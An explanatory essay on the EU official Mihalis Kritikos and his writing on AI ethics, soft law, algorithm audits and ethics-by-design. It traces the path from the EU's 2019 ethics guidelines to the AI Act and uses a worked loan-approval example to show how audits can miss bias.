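# Mihalis Kritikos on combining ethics and law in EU AI governance

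## Who Mihalis Kritikos is and what the EU debate was about

Mihalis Kritikos is a Greek lawyer and European Union official who works on the law and ethics of new technologies. Since 2018 he has written about artificial intelligence (AI) for members of the European Parliament, academics and readers of the Greek daily *Ta Nea*. The EU first responded to AI with voluntary ethical principles, and only later with a law that companies must obey. Much of his writing on AI is about what the principles are still useful for and which tasks need the law.

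### Career

Kritikos earned a doctorate in technology law at the London School of Economics, where he also taught EU law for several years. UACES, a scholarly association for European studies, gave his thesis its prize for the best in the field. He has lectured at several British universities and at the European Institute of Public Administration, which trains public officials, and was a senior associate at the law firm White & Case in Brussels. His fullest published biography, from the health data institute HDR UK, gives no years for these posts but dates his two books, one on EU policy towards genetically modified organisms, subtitled *The False Promise of Proceduralism* (2018), and *Ethical AI Surveillance in the Workplace* (2023).

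Kritikos's work at the European Parliament is easier to date, and he was publishing there by 2018. He was a legal and ethics adviser to the staff unit of STOA, the Panel for the Future of Science and Technology. The European Parliamentary Research Service, in its *AI Repository* (2021), describes STOA as a panel of 27 members of Parliament who assess the impact of new technologies and offer policy options to the Parliament's committees. Because the members are politicians, advisers and outside researchers do most of the writing. According to the Brussels School of Governance's *Mihalis Kritikos*, he wrote more than 50 publications there and helped to draft more than 15 Parliament reports and resolutions, on subjects from robots and blockchains to gene editing.

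Mihalis Kritikos was already working on AI governance by March 2019, a year before the Covid-19 pandemic reached Europe, when his briefing for the European Parliament on the law and ethics of AI came out. Mema, Lamont and Young Diogenes, in the podcast episode *Mihalis Kritikos on Governing AI*, introduce him as someone who began this work during the pandemic.

Sometime between January 2021, when he was still writing for STOA's blog, and March 2023, Kritikos moved to the European Commission, which proposes EU laws and oversees their application. He became a policy analyst on AI ethics in its research department. He had already managed research programmes for the Commission's Ethics Review Service before he joined the Parliament, according to an older biography from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, an Italian university. In ethics review, officials and outside experts check research projects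 that seek EU money, and a project that fails the check can lose its grant. This experience is relevant because ethics review enforces ethical principles through a contract.

On 1 September 2024 he also became secretary of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE), the first Greek in the post (ELIAMEP, 2024). The EGE is an independent panel of experts in law, the sciences, philosophy and ethics that advises the President of the Commission. Its secretariat is based in the Commission and, according to the EGE's presentation of its work, liaises with the EU institutions and coordinates the drafting. The secretary therefore organises the group's advice, but the appointed experts decide what it recommends.

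He was still EGE secretary in the summer of 2026, according to *[Πώς] μπορεί η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη να είναι ηθική και σύννομη;* (roughly, "[How] can AI be ethical and lawful?"), a study by Μήτρου, Ασσαέλ and colleagues (2026) that reflects information up to 30 June. He also holds two part-time academic positions, as a senior research fellow at ELIAMEP, a Greek foreign policy think tank, and as a teacher at the Brussels School of Governance. A newspaper byline of 28 July 2026 lists both, but it gives his title at the School as assistant professor, while the School's own page has "Adjunct Professor in Law". He no longer holds his posts at the Parliament and White & Case.

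### A company code, an ethics guideline and a law

The EU debate was about three kinds of rules. Self-regulation means rules that companies write and apply themselves. Soft law covers official texts without legal force, such as recommendations, codes and the ethics guidelines that the EU published in 2019. Binding regulation imposes duties that an authority or a court can enforce. All three can be worded almost identically, which makes them easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens when somebody breaks a rule.

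A bank might use software to decide who gets a loan, turn down an applicant in seconds, and refuse to say why when the applicant asks.

If the only rule is the bank's own code, which promises every customer an explanation, then only the bank judges whether it has broken that promise. It may discipline a manager, or it may decide that explanations cost too much and delete the promise. The applicant can complain, move to another bank or call a journalist. Outsiders can take legal action only if the promise became part of a contract or the bank misled customers with it, and they would then be relying on contract or consumer law rather than the code.

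Now suppose that an official guideline calls for developers and users of AI to make automated decisions explainable. The bank can no longer quietly rewrite the text, but no authority can fine it for ignoring the guideline, and the applicant has no legal claim. The guideline still gives critics a public standard for judging the bank. A public body can also make compliance a condition of a contract, and legislators can later copy the wording into a statute.

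The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, is binding. It classes software that judges individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, and it gives people a right to an explanation when such a system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects them. Once those provisions apply, a bank that gives no explanation is breaking the law, whether or not it agrees with the rule, and the applicant can complain to an authority with powers to investigate.

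In *Ετος καμπής για τον αλγοριθμικό έλεγχο* ("A turning-point year for algorithmic control"), Kritikos (2026) expected that explaining how AI works would become a regulatory requirement as well as a company practice during 2026, because the technology was moving into sensitive decisions such as loan approval and medical diagnosis.

But other laws already applied to the bank before the AI Act. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has allowed people to ask for human review of many fully automated decisions, and bans on discrimination apply to a bank whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. So when officials and scholars argued about "ethics or law" for AI, they were debating whether to supplement existing law with more principles or with new duties specific to AI.

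Each kind of rule has advantages. A company knows its own product better than any inspector does and can change an internal rule overnight. Governments can agree on guidelines quickly and revise them when the technology changes. Legislation is slow, and a duty written for last year's systems may fit this year's badly. But voluntary rules work best on the companies that need them least. A firm that profits from an opaque system has little reason to make it transparent just because a guideline recommends it.

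### From the robotics resolution to the AI Act

The EU took seven and a half years to get from a parliamentary request to a law in force:

- February 2017: the European Parliament asks the Commission for civil-law rules on robotics and attaches an ethical code for robotics engineers.
- April 2018: the Commission publishes an AI strategy and promises ethics guidelines.
- June 2018: the Commission appoints the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI.
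- April 2019: the expert group publishes the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.
- July 2019: Ursula von der Leyen, about to become Commission President, promises legislation on AI.
- February 2020: the Commission sets out options for a binding law in a white paper.
- October 2020: the Parliament asks for a regulation that would turn ethical principles into legal obligations.
- April 2021: the Commission proposes the AI Act.
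- December 2023: negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agree on the text.
- August 2024: the AI Act enters into force.

The dates support part of the case for soft law. The expert group produced its guidelines in about ten months, whereas the AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force. Μήτρου and colleagues recount that large language models spread so fast and unexpectedly during the negotiations that legislators had to add definitions and rules for general-purpose models at a late stage.

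The 2017 resolution already called for both ethics and law, so the list does not show ethics coming first and law then replacing it. The outcome was still open in 2019. In *EU guidelines on ethics in artificial intelligence*, a Parliament briefing from September of that year, Madiega described possible next steps ranging from further soft-law guidance, through technical standards, to legislation, and reported calls for common binding rules on transparency and on assessing effects on fundamental rights.

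Tambiama Madiega, not Kritikos, wrote that briefing. It is easy to misattribute because it covers a subject Kritikos also wrote about, appeared in the same year as his own AI briefing, and carries the Parliament's name, as his does. But the two texts came from different offices. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists Madiega's under its Members' Research Service and Kritikos's March 2019 briefing under STOA. Madiega's account of the guidelines is good evidence of the state of the debate, but not of what Kritikos thought.

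### Who is speaking in each kind of source

Kritikos has written as a parliamentary adviser, a Commission official and a private commentator, and a statement he made in one role cannot be taken as his view in another. The briefings he signed for the Parliament are the best evidence of his views in the STOA years. Under the research service's standard notice, the author alone is responsible for the content, which does not represent an official position of the Parliament. But briefings are meant to inform legislators, and much of their content reports what others have proposed, so the relevant passages are those in which Kritikos makes a judgement or recommendation.

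Kritikos helped to draft more than 15 reports and resolutions, but members of Parliament amended and voted on the texts, and the biographies do not say which passages came from him. A resolution therefore can't be treated as a statement of his opinion.

STOA's blog posts need careful reading because many of them exist to announce something else. In the summer of 2020 the research service published a study called *Artificial intelligence: From ethics to policy* and, in the same month, a blog post with the same title. When an adviser signs a post like that, the argument in it comes from the study, not the adviser. Posts about events are similar. In *Digital revolution and legal evolution*, Kritikos (2021) presented the Athens Roundtable on AI and the rule of law, held the previous November. His choice of what to stress may hint at his interests, but it's weak evidence of what he believes.

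The slides from his Commission years are even further from personal opinion. In *Ethical aspects of AI*, Kritikos (2023) spoke under the Commission's name and subtitled the talk "The viewpoint of the EU". One slide lists regulatory challenges, including the lack of an agreed definition of AI and the need to balance innovation against ethical governance. He may well agree with the EU policy he presented, but the slides can't show whether he does.

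His work for the EGE raises the same difficulty. On 16 November 2026, the group and the Commission's Chief Scientific Advisors published a joint statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which calls for effective enforcement of the AI Act and stronger testing of high-risk and highly autonomous systems. Much of the statement is consistent with what Kritikos has written under his own name, but it is the two groups' advice.

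Kritikos speaks most freely in his newspaper articles. His 2026 bylines in *Ta Nea* list ELIAMEP and the Brussels School but not the Commission, which fits a writer giving a personal view. The articles are short and written for the general public, so he asserts more than he proves. Most of the January article is forecasts, several of them from experts he does not name. Near the end, he gives his own judgement that AI cannot develop unchecked and that a fair spread of its benefits requires stricter rules on accountability and transparency.

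With those distinctions in mind, Kritikos's position looks fairly stable across the sources. He holds that ethical principles are most useful early, while engineers are still designing a system, and that voluntary promises cannot replace duties that an authority can enforce. He also thinks that passing a law is not enough. In *Η Ελλάδα απέναντι στην πρόκληση του AI Act* ("Greece facing the challenge of the AI Act"), Kritikos (2026) wants systems to comply from the design stage and argues that the success of the supervised test environments under the new Greek law will depend on how well they are applied.

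## Algorithm audits: from voluntary checks to legal duties

An algorithm audit is an examination of a decision-making program and of how an organisation uses it. Some auditors look only for technical errors. Kritikos is mainly interested in ethics audits, in which the auditor also asks whether the program treats people fairly and whether anyone should be using it for that purpose. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation works out whom a program could harm, and how, before starting to use it. In 2018 no general EU law on algorithms required either, though the GDPR demanded a related assessment for risky uses of personal data. Kritikos began to argue that this might have to change.

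### Hidden values and home-made fairness tests

In *What if algorithms could abide by ethical principles?*, Kritikos (2018) starts his argument with developers' choices about which data to include or exclude and how much weight to give each item. He treats these choices as value judgements, which can carry racial or sexual bias even when nobody intends it.

Kritikos (2018) had made a broader version of the point that June in *What if technologies shaped the law?*, which took up the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's idea that computer code regulates conduct much as law does. A car that will not start until the driver fastens the seat belt enforces a rule without a police officer or judge. Algorithms were already helping to decide who got credit, healthcare, welfare and jobs, so Kritikos asked whether EU legislators would accept that "codes codify values" and stop leaving them to engineers.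 He also feared that responsibility would shift from the state to the individual user.

Bias in such systems is hard to spot from outside because a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern. Kritikos's November examples are mostly American and British: credit scoring that disadvantaged communities of colour, UK councils using predictive software to pick out families for attention from child services, and COMPAS, a program that US judges consult on the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its maker disputed this using a different test of fairness, saying that a given score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants.

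Another of his examples, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, may be the best argument for outside auditors, although it looks out of place because the deception was deliberate. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the test would be and built software that cut emissions while the test was running.

By late 2018 companies were selling or building their own fairness checks. Kritikos mentions Audit-AI from the recruitment-software firm Pymetrics, Facebook's Fairness Flow, the auditing consultancy ORCAA, and open-source software from IBM that helps developers understand how their systems reach decisions. He complains that no established certification procedure covered bias or transparency, partly because there were no standards to certify against. A company could therefore choose a definition of fairness, test its product against it and announce the result.

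Kritikos concluded that algorithmic audits "may need to become a legal requirement". Ethics committees, accreditation bodies and certification agencies would carry them out. These bodies would evaluate proposed uses in highly sensitive or safety-critical fields and investigate suspected violations of rights. They would also consider whether using an algorithm is legitimate at all in a setting such as criminal sentencing or lethal weapons, which no toolkit for measuring bias can determine.

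A compulsory check can become less useful over time, as Kritikos had noticed in research ethics. Researchers who want EU money must already pass an ethics check, but in *What if technologies challenged our ethical norms?*, Kritikos (2018) called the checklists behind it "increasingly incomplete" because they treat morality as fixed while technology changes what people find acceptable. He thought the EU might need to consider remedies such as ethics audits and a harmonised way of accrediting research ethics committees.

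### An illustration: one lender, two tests

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 600 in each group would repay it. The lender's program approves 60% of applicants from group A and 42% from group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 600 | 420 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 378 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 60 | 222 |

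The lender decides to test whether approved borrowers in both groups repay at the same rate. The program passes because 540 of 600 borrowers in one group repaid, as did 378 of 420 in the other, which is 90% in each. The lender has not faked anything, and a bank has good reason to care about repayment rates.

An outside auditor would start with the people the lender turned away. Of the 600 people in group A who would have repaid, 540 (90%) got a loan, compared with 378 of 600 (63%) in group B. The program wrongly refuses nearly four times as many good borrowers in group B, and the lender's test can't detect this because it leaves out everyone who was refused.

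The 18-point gap in approvals would not prove discrimination by itself, because some gap would be expected if fewer people in group B could afford a loan. To find out whether this explains the gap, the auditor has to estimate the last row of the table, which nobody observes directly. Records of how refused applicants repaid other lenders would help, as would a trial in which the lender approved some borderline cases. The auditor would also ask whether a seemingly neutral item such as a postcode was acting as a proxy for group membership, whether applicants could get a refusal explained and reviewed, and whether the program should be used to make decisions without human involvement.

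If the audit is voluntary, the lender can refuse to hand over the data, dismiss the auditor or withhold the report. A well-drafted legal duty removes those options and lets an authority order changes. But if the law requires only "an audit", the lender could run its own repayment test every year and pass every time. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that the term "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, that some laws using it may refer only to a self-assessment, and that an inadequate audit can make a bad system look acceptable.

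Kritikos's list of outside bodies deals with part of the difficulty, but he doesn't settle in his November note who would pay them, which measure of fairness they would apply or what would follow a failed audit. Researchers at Inria, the French institute for digital sciences, went further on the auditor's powers in a study for STOA. In *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*, Kritikos (2019) summarised their view that providers should have to prove that their systems meet the requirements, and that supervisors need the right to inspect source code and, if necessary, training data. Publishing the code would not be enough, since most people can't read it. These are Inria's recommendations, though they fit his own proposal well.

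In *Algorithmic decision-making*, a set of slides for an event at the Parliament, Karapiperis (2020) suggested how organisations and a regulator might share the work of checking algorithms. An organisation would have to write its own impact assessment, covering the system's purpose, its intended use and a plan for reducing harm, and renew it regularly. The public could take part and challenge failures. A European regulator, if the EU created one, would audit the highly sensitive assessments. Inspectors would not have to examine every program, but low-risk systems would still depend largely on self-assessment.

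### The March 2019 case for law and soft law

In March 2019, Kritikos extended the argument from audits to AI regulation as a whole. He wrote in *Artificial Intelligence ante portas* (Latin for "at the gates") that AI in Europe had so far grown "in a regulatory void" (Kritikos, 2019). There were codes of conduct and guidelines, but very few legal initiatives dealt with AI as a whole, and no general rule or court decision addressed its particular problems.

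"Void" is too strong, because the GDPR already covered many automated decisions. The briefing itself mentions EU financial rules that had required investment firms since January 2018 to give details of the algorithms behind their trades.

He then argued that a comprehensive regulatory response was essential because AI systems can act autonomously and are complex, opaque and unpredictable, so they can harm many different kinds of people. He also warned against reducing legal governance to the technical optimisation of algorithms. The lender in the illustration would make that mistake if it adjusted the program until the repayment figures matched and then considered its legal duties met.

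Kritikos called for a "strict and efficient" ethical framework to complement existing national and EU law, based on values in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights such as dignity and non-discrimination. He also proposed using soft law to anticipate developments that legislators could not foresee. His two examples were technology assessments and "real-time ethics audits", which check a technology while it is still being developed.

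The rights and duties he wanted in law, or wanted legislators to consider, were more concrete:

- People could refuse profiling, demand an explanation of a decision made with AI, appeal against it and obtain redress.
- Developers would have to respect users' human rights and civil liberties and keep AI systems under uninterrupted human control.
- Organisations using AI would remain legally responsible for any damage, and liability rules would divide responsibility clearly among designers, manufacturers, service providers and end users.
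- Organisations would need workable procedures for obtaining informed consent.
- Courts that used AI would have to meet common standards.
- Algorithmic impact assessments and audits "may need to become a legal requirement".

The briefing therefore treats audits both as soft law and as a possible legal duty, and Kritikos doesn't explain how the two fit together. The most natural explanation is that they apply at different stages. An exploratory audit can be done before anyone knows what rules a technology needs, while a compulsory audit applies to a system that already makes decisions about people or is about to. The two could also work together, with a statute requiring the lender to submit to an audit and guidelines, which are easier to revise, setting out what the auditor should look for. The guidelines would then supply some of the standards that Kritikos had complained were missing in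 November.

### Did he want an AI law?

Kritikos calls comprehensive regulation essential, but near the end of the briefing he seems to take back part of this argument. He asks EU legislators to "evaluate carefully" whether AI-enabled decision-making needs specific regulation and whether they should introduce rights of appeal and redress.

The text suggests that he was convinced AI needed binding rules but had not decided whether they belonged in a separate AI law. It supports this reading better than plain indecision. A comprehensive response can consist of amendments to many existing laws, and much of the briefing suggests this approach. He wants to change civil liability rules, make product safety and consumer protection rules cover AI, and balance the GDPR with the protection of trade secrets. He had also written the previous summer that "technology itself is not a reason to regulate".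 On that view, a lender's use of AI matters because of its effect on applicants, which an existing law may already cover.

Kritikos is inconsistent about the right of appeal. In one passage he says that new rights, including appeal, need to be introduced, but a few paragraphs later he asks legislators to consider whether to introduce it. His concluding remarks reuse sentences from his 2018 notes, and briefings for politicians who have yet to decide tend to leave decisions open, which may explain the inconsistency. Citing the briefing as a call for what became the AI Act would be an overstatement, but citing it as scepticism about regulation would be a worse one.

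### Slow laws and shifting definitions

Kritikos had himself set out the main objection to legislating. In *What if law shaped technologies?* (2018), he observed that by the time new rules become binding, they often cover only a minor part of a technology's effects. The 2019 briefing adds that there was no international agreement on what AI was, and that existing definitions were either too broad or too tied to one sector. Without a clear definition, companies can't tell whether a law applies to them and courts will struggle to enforce it.

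His first answer is a broad, technology-neutral definition, which would identify systems by features such as their function and degree of autonomy instead of by programming technique. If no definition can cover every use, he suggests more flexible kinds of law:

- Delegated acts let the Commission update the non-essential parts of a law without a full new legislative procedure.
- Sunset clauses force legislators to revisit a rule after a fixed period.
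- Experimental legislation lets them try a rule out before making it permanent; regulatory sandboxes belong to the same family.

He also pointed to EU agencies such as the European Medicines Agency, whose opinions and guidelines carry authority even when they aren't binding, because they are specific and rest on expert evidence. A statute creates each agency, whose soft law then keeps the regime up to date.

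These answers are good, but each has a drawback. A broad definition may cover simple software that needs no special rules. A sunset clause leaves companies unsure what the law will be in five years, and it works only if legislators do the review properly. Delegated acts give power to officials, and Kritikos conceded in the same June note that such acts can involve important political choices even though they appear technical.

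The objection is also weaker against audits than against detailed technical rules. A law that tells lenders how to build a credit model will age quickly, but one that requires an independent audit of any automated system that decides on loans can survive several changes of technology, because it is tied to the loan decision rather than the model's design. Auditors would still need to update their methods, and a single audit would not be enough. Kritikos calls AI systems "unstable objects" of scrutiny, and a program that keeps learning may behave differently a year after it passes an audit.

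His emphasis changed between the two texts. In June 2018 he wrote that no law can capture a technology's full complexity or predict its future, and concluded that EU law must become more proactive. In March 2019 he reused the first half of that sentence, but proposed using soft law to anticipate developments.

### From suggestion to parliamentary demand

By June 2020, ethics guidelines had multiplied, and Kritikos (2020), in *Artificial intelligence*, asked whether they could be applied, who was responsible for applying them consistently, and whether there should be mechanisms for monitoring and enforcement. The post introduced a study by the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe, who proposed that organisations assess the ethical problems of a system and publish an "Accountability Report" in response. Kritikos also relayed her concern that small companies might not be able to afford the process.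 Compulsory audits raise the same concern, and limiting them to sensitive uses, such as loan decisions, would only partly address it.

Others were harsher about voluntary ethics. Wagner and a co-author described corporate self-regulation, including the fashion for company ethics boards, as a strategy for avoiding regulation. At a STOA workshop in March 2021, a panel of politicians, engineers, academics and developers agreed that neither self-regulation nor certification schemes were sufficient to deal with algorithmic bias. García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues (2021) reported this conclusion in *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* without adding their own. The panel's view raises a problem for Kritikos's 2018 proposal, which counted certification agencies among the auditors. A certificate means little unless somebody has set a demanding standard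 and can act when a system fails to meet it.

The Parliament had taken a similar position the previous autumn. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020) cites both the November 2018 note and the March 2019 briefing. The legal affairs committee wrote there that common ethical principles "are only efficient where they are also enshrined in law" and where someone is responsible for checking compliance. It also recommended soft law wherever legislation would be premature. The full Parliament backed the recommendations by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The recommendations are close to Kritikos's combination of law and soft law, but the committee cited his two texts among dozens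 of laws, resolutions and studies, so the citations don't show that he influenced its position.

Some governments made checks compulsory in narrower fields. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin lists Canada's mandatory impact assessments for federal institutions and a New York City bill of November 2021 requiring annual bias audits of AI hiring systems. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) notes that Greece's Law 4961/2022 made algorithmic impact assessments mandatory for public bodies. Neither the Canadian nor the Greek duty would cover the private lender in the illustration.

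Kritikos was still asking for outside scrutiny in July 2026. In his chapter of the study by Μήτρου and colleagues, he wants Greece to base its model of responsible innovation on independent oversight bodies that check algorithms and on transparency about the state's use of AI. He also wants independent audits of Pharos, Greece's EU-backed AI computing centre, so that it serves the public interest and does not become a tool of the government or large companies.

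## The expert group's guidelines and ethics-by-design

An auditor may discover that a lending program's refusals cannot be explained, but by then the bank has paid for the program, and fixing it may mean starting again. Kritikos therefore also wanted ethics to be considered earlier. Ethics-by-design means turning ethical principles into requirements that a system must meet from the first design stage, much as engineers already plan for speed or security. The EU's best-known list of such requirements came from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG).

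### Ten requirements become seven

The Commission asked the group for ethics guidelines and for recommendations on policy and investment, as the group's coordinator, Smuha (2019), recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group kept questions of regulation for the recommendations, so the lack of proposals for new law in the guidelines doesn't mean that its members thought law unnecessary.

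The AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 18 December 2018. The group wrote that the guidelines were not legally binding and were not meant to replace or discourage regulation. In this version, trustworthy AI had two components. It needed an "ethical purpose", which included respect for fundamental rights and existing law, and technical robustness, because a well-meant system can still do harm if it is badly built. The group derived ten requirements from these components.

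More than 500 comments came in, and the group presented the final text on 8 April 2019. Trustworthy AI now had three parts: it had to be lawful, ethical and robust. Obeying the law thus became a condition in its own right, but the group gave advice only on the ethical and robust parts and took legal compliance for granted. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) sets out the seven requirements of the final version:

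- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and a human can supervise the system.
- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is accurate, secure and reliable, and there is a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- **Privacy and data governance:** the organisation protects personal data, looks after its quality and controls who has access.
- **Transparency:** people know that they are dealing with AI, learn what it can and cannot do, and get explanations suited to them.
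- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** developers avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible to people with disabilities.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** developers consider society, future generations and other living beings.
- **Accountability:** somebody answers for the results, auditors can assess the algorithms, data and design process, and people can obtain redress.

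The list shrank from ten requirements to seven mostly because items were merged. Safety joined robustness, data governance joined privacy, human oversight joined respect for autonomy, and "design for all" joined non-discrimination. Only societal and environmental well-being had no counterpart in the draft's list.

The group also wrote a list of questions to help organisations check their own systems. After a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders, the AI HLEG published the list in July as the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). According to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI*, organisations could add or ignore questions as they saw fit, and no certification scheme showed who had used the list.

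### What Kritikos took from the draft

Kritikos's briefing of March 2019 appeared about three weeks before the final guidelines, so it describes the draft, which had ten requirements and no separate "lawful" part. Kritikos reported that the group wanted AI to be human-centric and to have an ethical purpose. He highlighted the group's advice to build the requirements in from the earliest design phase, to make systems auditable, especially in critical situations, and to set up a specific process for accountability.

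His wording follows the group's summary almost phrase by phrase, so he is reporting its advice rather than making his own argument. His selection from the summary's 15 pieces of advice is more revealing. He kept about four, including auditability, which he had been writing about since the previous year. He left out the AI HLEG's warning that the requirements can conflict, for example because transparency can make misuse easier, and finding and correcting bias may clash with protecting privacy.

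Kritikos also wrote of a regulatory void, whereas the group had written that "no legal vacuum currently exists", because Europe already had laws that applied to AI.

### The case for starting at the design stage

Kritikos had begun to make his own case in September 2018, in his note on technologies and ethical norms. Scientists usually dealt with ethics by obtaining approval before a clinical trial or an animal experiment, and then got on with the work. Kritikos called this the "ethics as a constraint" approach and wanted to move away from it. By then, people working on nanotechnology, gene editing and information technology were starting to treat ethics as part of design.

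His main reason, which also lay behind his complaint about ethics checklists, was that technology changes the norms by which people judge it. Wearable cameras make the usual rules on informed consent and anonymity harder to apply, and autonomous robots challenge ideas about who is responsible for an action. He also cited research suggesting that people facing a hard moral dilemma choose the utilitarian answer, the one with the best overall outcome, more often on a smartphone than on a personal computer. The smartphone research is thin support for a general claim about morality, but the camera example is convincing. A committee that approves a project once, against a fixed list, will miss problems that appear only when people start using the product. Kritikos wanted procedures with no fixed ranking of principles, so that people could settle conflicts between values in context.

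In March 2019 Kritikos also argued that ethics-by-design could ensure that regulatory policy "proactively adapts" to disruptive technologies and influences their design. He gave no example. The influence on design is plausible, because a bank that decides at the outset to give every rejected applicant a reason can choose a model that makes this possible. It is less clear that policy would adapt, because regulators learn nothing from a private design process unless somebody has to tell them about it, and ethics-by-design does not by itself create a duty to report.

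Kritikos suggested the charter on robotics, which the Parliament had attached to its resolution of February 2017, as a model for AI. The charter contains two codes, one for the engineers who build robots and one for the committees that review research ethics, as well as separate "licences" for designers and users. Despite the name, nobody had to apply for a licence. The designers' licence is a list of instructions, such as making sure that people can recognise a robot as a robot. Kritikos valued the charter because it dealt with process and gave each group its own tasks, whereas most ethics codes only list values. In 2018 he had called the resolution "a step in the right direction", and by 2019 he thought it could serve as a governance model for AI. He also wanted to consider new principles, including a right not to be measured and a right to meaningful human contact for people looked after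 by care robots.

The charter had the same weakness as the later guidelines. Parliament can pass a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law, but the resolution can't oblige a designer to do anything.

Kritikos ended his discussion of ethics-by-design in both texts by hoping that a new "social contract" on responsible innovation would draw attention to the limits of ethical expertise, which "claims to represent the entirety of societal concerns". He did not develop this point, but it applies well to the AI HLEG, whose members he described as coming mostly from academia and industry. Such a group can know a great deal about AI and still represent poorly the people whose loans or benefits depend on it. In the 2018 note he also complained that the opinions of expert ethics groups often remain detached from how technology develops. Since 2024 he has organised the work of one of these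 groups, the EGE.

### Two studies and their presenter

In his June 2020 post on applying and enforcing the many new guidelines, Kritikos also asked whether technical solutions such as ethics-by-design were "sufficient to get from AI ethics to specific policy and legislation". He left the answer to Aimee van Wynsberghe, whose study for STOA he was presenting.

Van Wynsberghe treated AI as a continuing social experiment. She argued that organisations should set ethical limits before they start, be clear about what nobody yet knows, and keep monitoring the results. The study's advice was for public bodies that want to use AI and the companies that build it for them. She wanted them to log their ethical decisions before putting a system into use, as a first step towards accountability.

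Kritikos's own contribution was to pick out the three options that seemed to him most applicable to the regulatory debate: a certification scheme for "data hygiene", a demonstration that the AI application has clear goals, and the published Accountability Report. He didn't explain the choice, though each could give outsiders something to check. The concerns in the post are van Wynsberghe's. They include the cost to small companies, what ethicists should do, who should carry out each part of the assessment, and whether one process could suit every sector. Kritikos concluded that the framework "appears to ensure accountability and transparency". That is generous, because a report makes an organisation accountable only if somebody can act on it.

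Kritikos (2020) published a second post in July, *Mapping the AI ethics initiatives terrain*, to introduce STOA's *The ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020). In that study, Eleanor Bird and colleagues at the University of the West of England surveyed ethics initiatives around the world. They found growing agreement that AI should be accountable and auditable, and that new standards should define measurable, testable levels of transparency. They also found neglected subjects, including energy use, the exploitation of workers and AI-assisted financial crime.

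Some of the researchers' proposals would have changed the law considerably. They wanted developers to have to prove that a system is safe and benefits the public, so that a bank would have to show this before using a program, rather than a rejected applicant having to prove harm afterwards. They also proposed a single regulatory body that would give national regulators detailed instructions. Kritikos reported both ideas without endorsing either. He did call the suggestions about sharing the benefits of AI and supporting precarious workers "of particular importance", though he may have been repeating the researchers' emphasis. He judged the study "a useful starting point" that could help policymakers find common ground. The post is therefore not evidence that Kritikos wanted a single European AI regulator in 2020.

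### From a value to a programmer's task

The Commission's research department later commissioned a much more practical text, Dainow and Brey's *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which sets out a method for applicants to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. SHERPA, an EU-funded project on AI and ethics, had warned that researchers lacked guidance and that the EU therefore risked funding AI projects that damaged human rights, as its *Ethics by Design* explains.

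Kritikos was one of ten reviewers. The acknowledgements list him among the staff of the Commission's research ethics sector, so he had moved there by November 2021. They do not record what he changed. The chapter on privacy still contains two unsigned comments, apparently from reviewers, but nothing connects either to him. One is a request for requirements on data trusts.

Dainow and Brey start from six principles, which are close to the expert group's seven but have no separate heading for technical robustness. They turn each principle into requirements and then into tasks for six phases of development. They give a system that approves personal loans as an example of one that needs a high degree of transparency.

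The value is that people should be able to know and understand a system's purpose, inputs and operations. The requirement that follows for the loan program is that it must explain each decision in a form that a human can read. A program that manages appointments affects people less and needs less transparency. The developers of the loan program would then have work to do in every phase:

1. **Objectives:** they check whether what they want the program to do leaves room for explanations.
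2. **Requirements:** they compare possible techniques and may reject some kinds of deep learning as too opaque.
3. **High-level design:** they plan a way to tell applicants that a program is judging them, and a log of each decision and the data behind it.
4. **Data collection:** they record how they looked for bias in the data and what they corrected.
5. **Detailed development:** they build the log, document the code and find out how far anyone can understand the program's decisions.
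6. **Testing:** they give users the explanations and check whether they understand them.

Dainow and Brey do not consider a system successfully completed if it works but fails its ethical requirements. If users do not understand the system, developers should treat that as seriously as a software bug. By that standard, a loan program that predicted repayment perfectly but could not provide reasons for its decisions would be unfinished.

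This is an advance on telling a bank to "be transparent", because an outsider could check whether the developers had done each task. But much still depends on the developers' judgement, because Dainow and Brey attach phrases such as "where possible" and "whenever relevant" to many of the tasks and don't say how good an explanation has to be.

The guidelines also include a yes/no checklist, the kind of tool Kritikos had criticised in 2018. To keep it from becoming a formality, anyone who answers "no" must explain how the project will reduce the risk. Developers should also update their risk assessment as they learn more, consult people the system will affect, and keep monitoring it in use. The consultation partly addresses his concern about experts who speak for everybody, provided that developers listen.

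### What a grant can enforce

Dainow and Brey's guidance is optional for applicants, creates no new obligations and is not official EU guidance, although they write "MUST" in capitals throughout. It can still affect what researchers do, because applicants have to pass the ethics review to get EU research money. They may choose how to show that they meet the review's standards.

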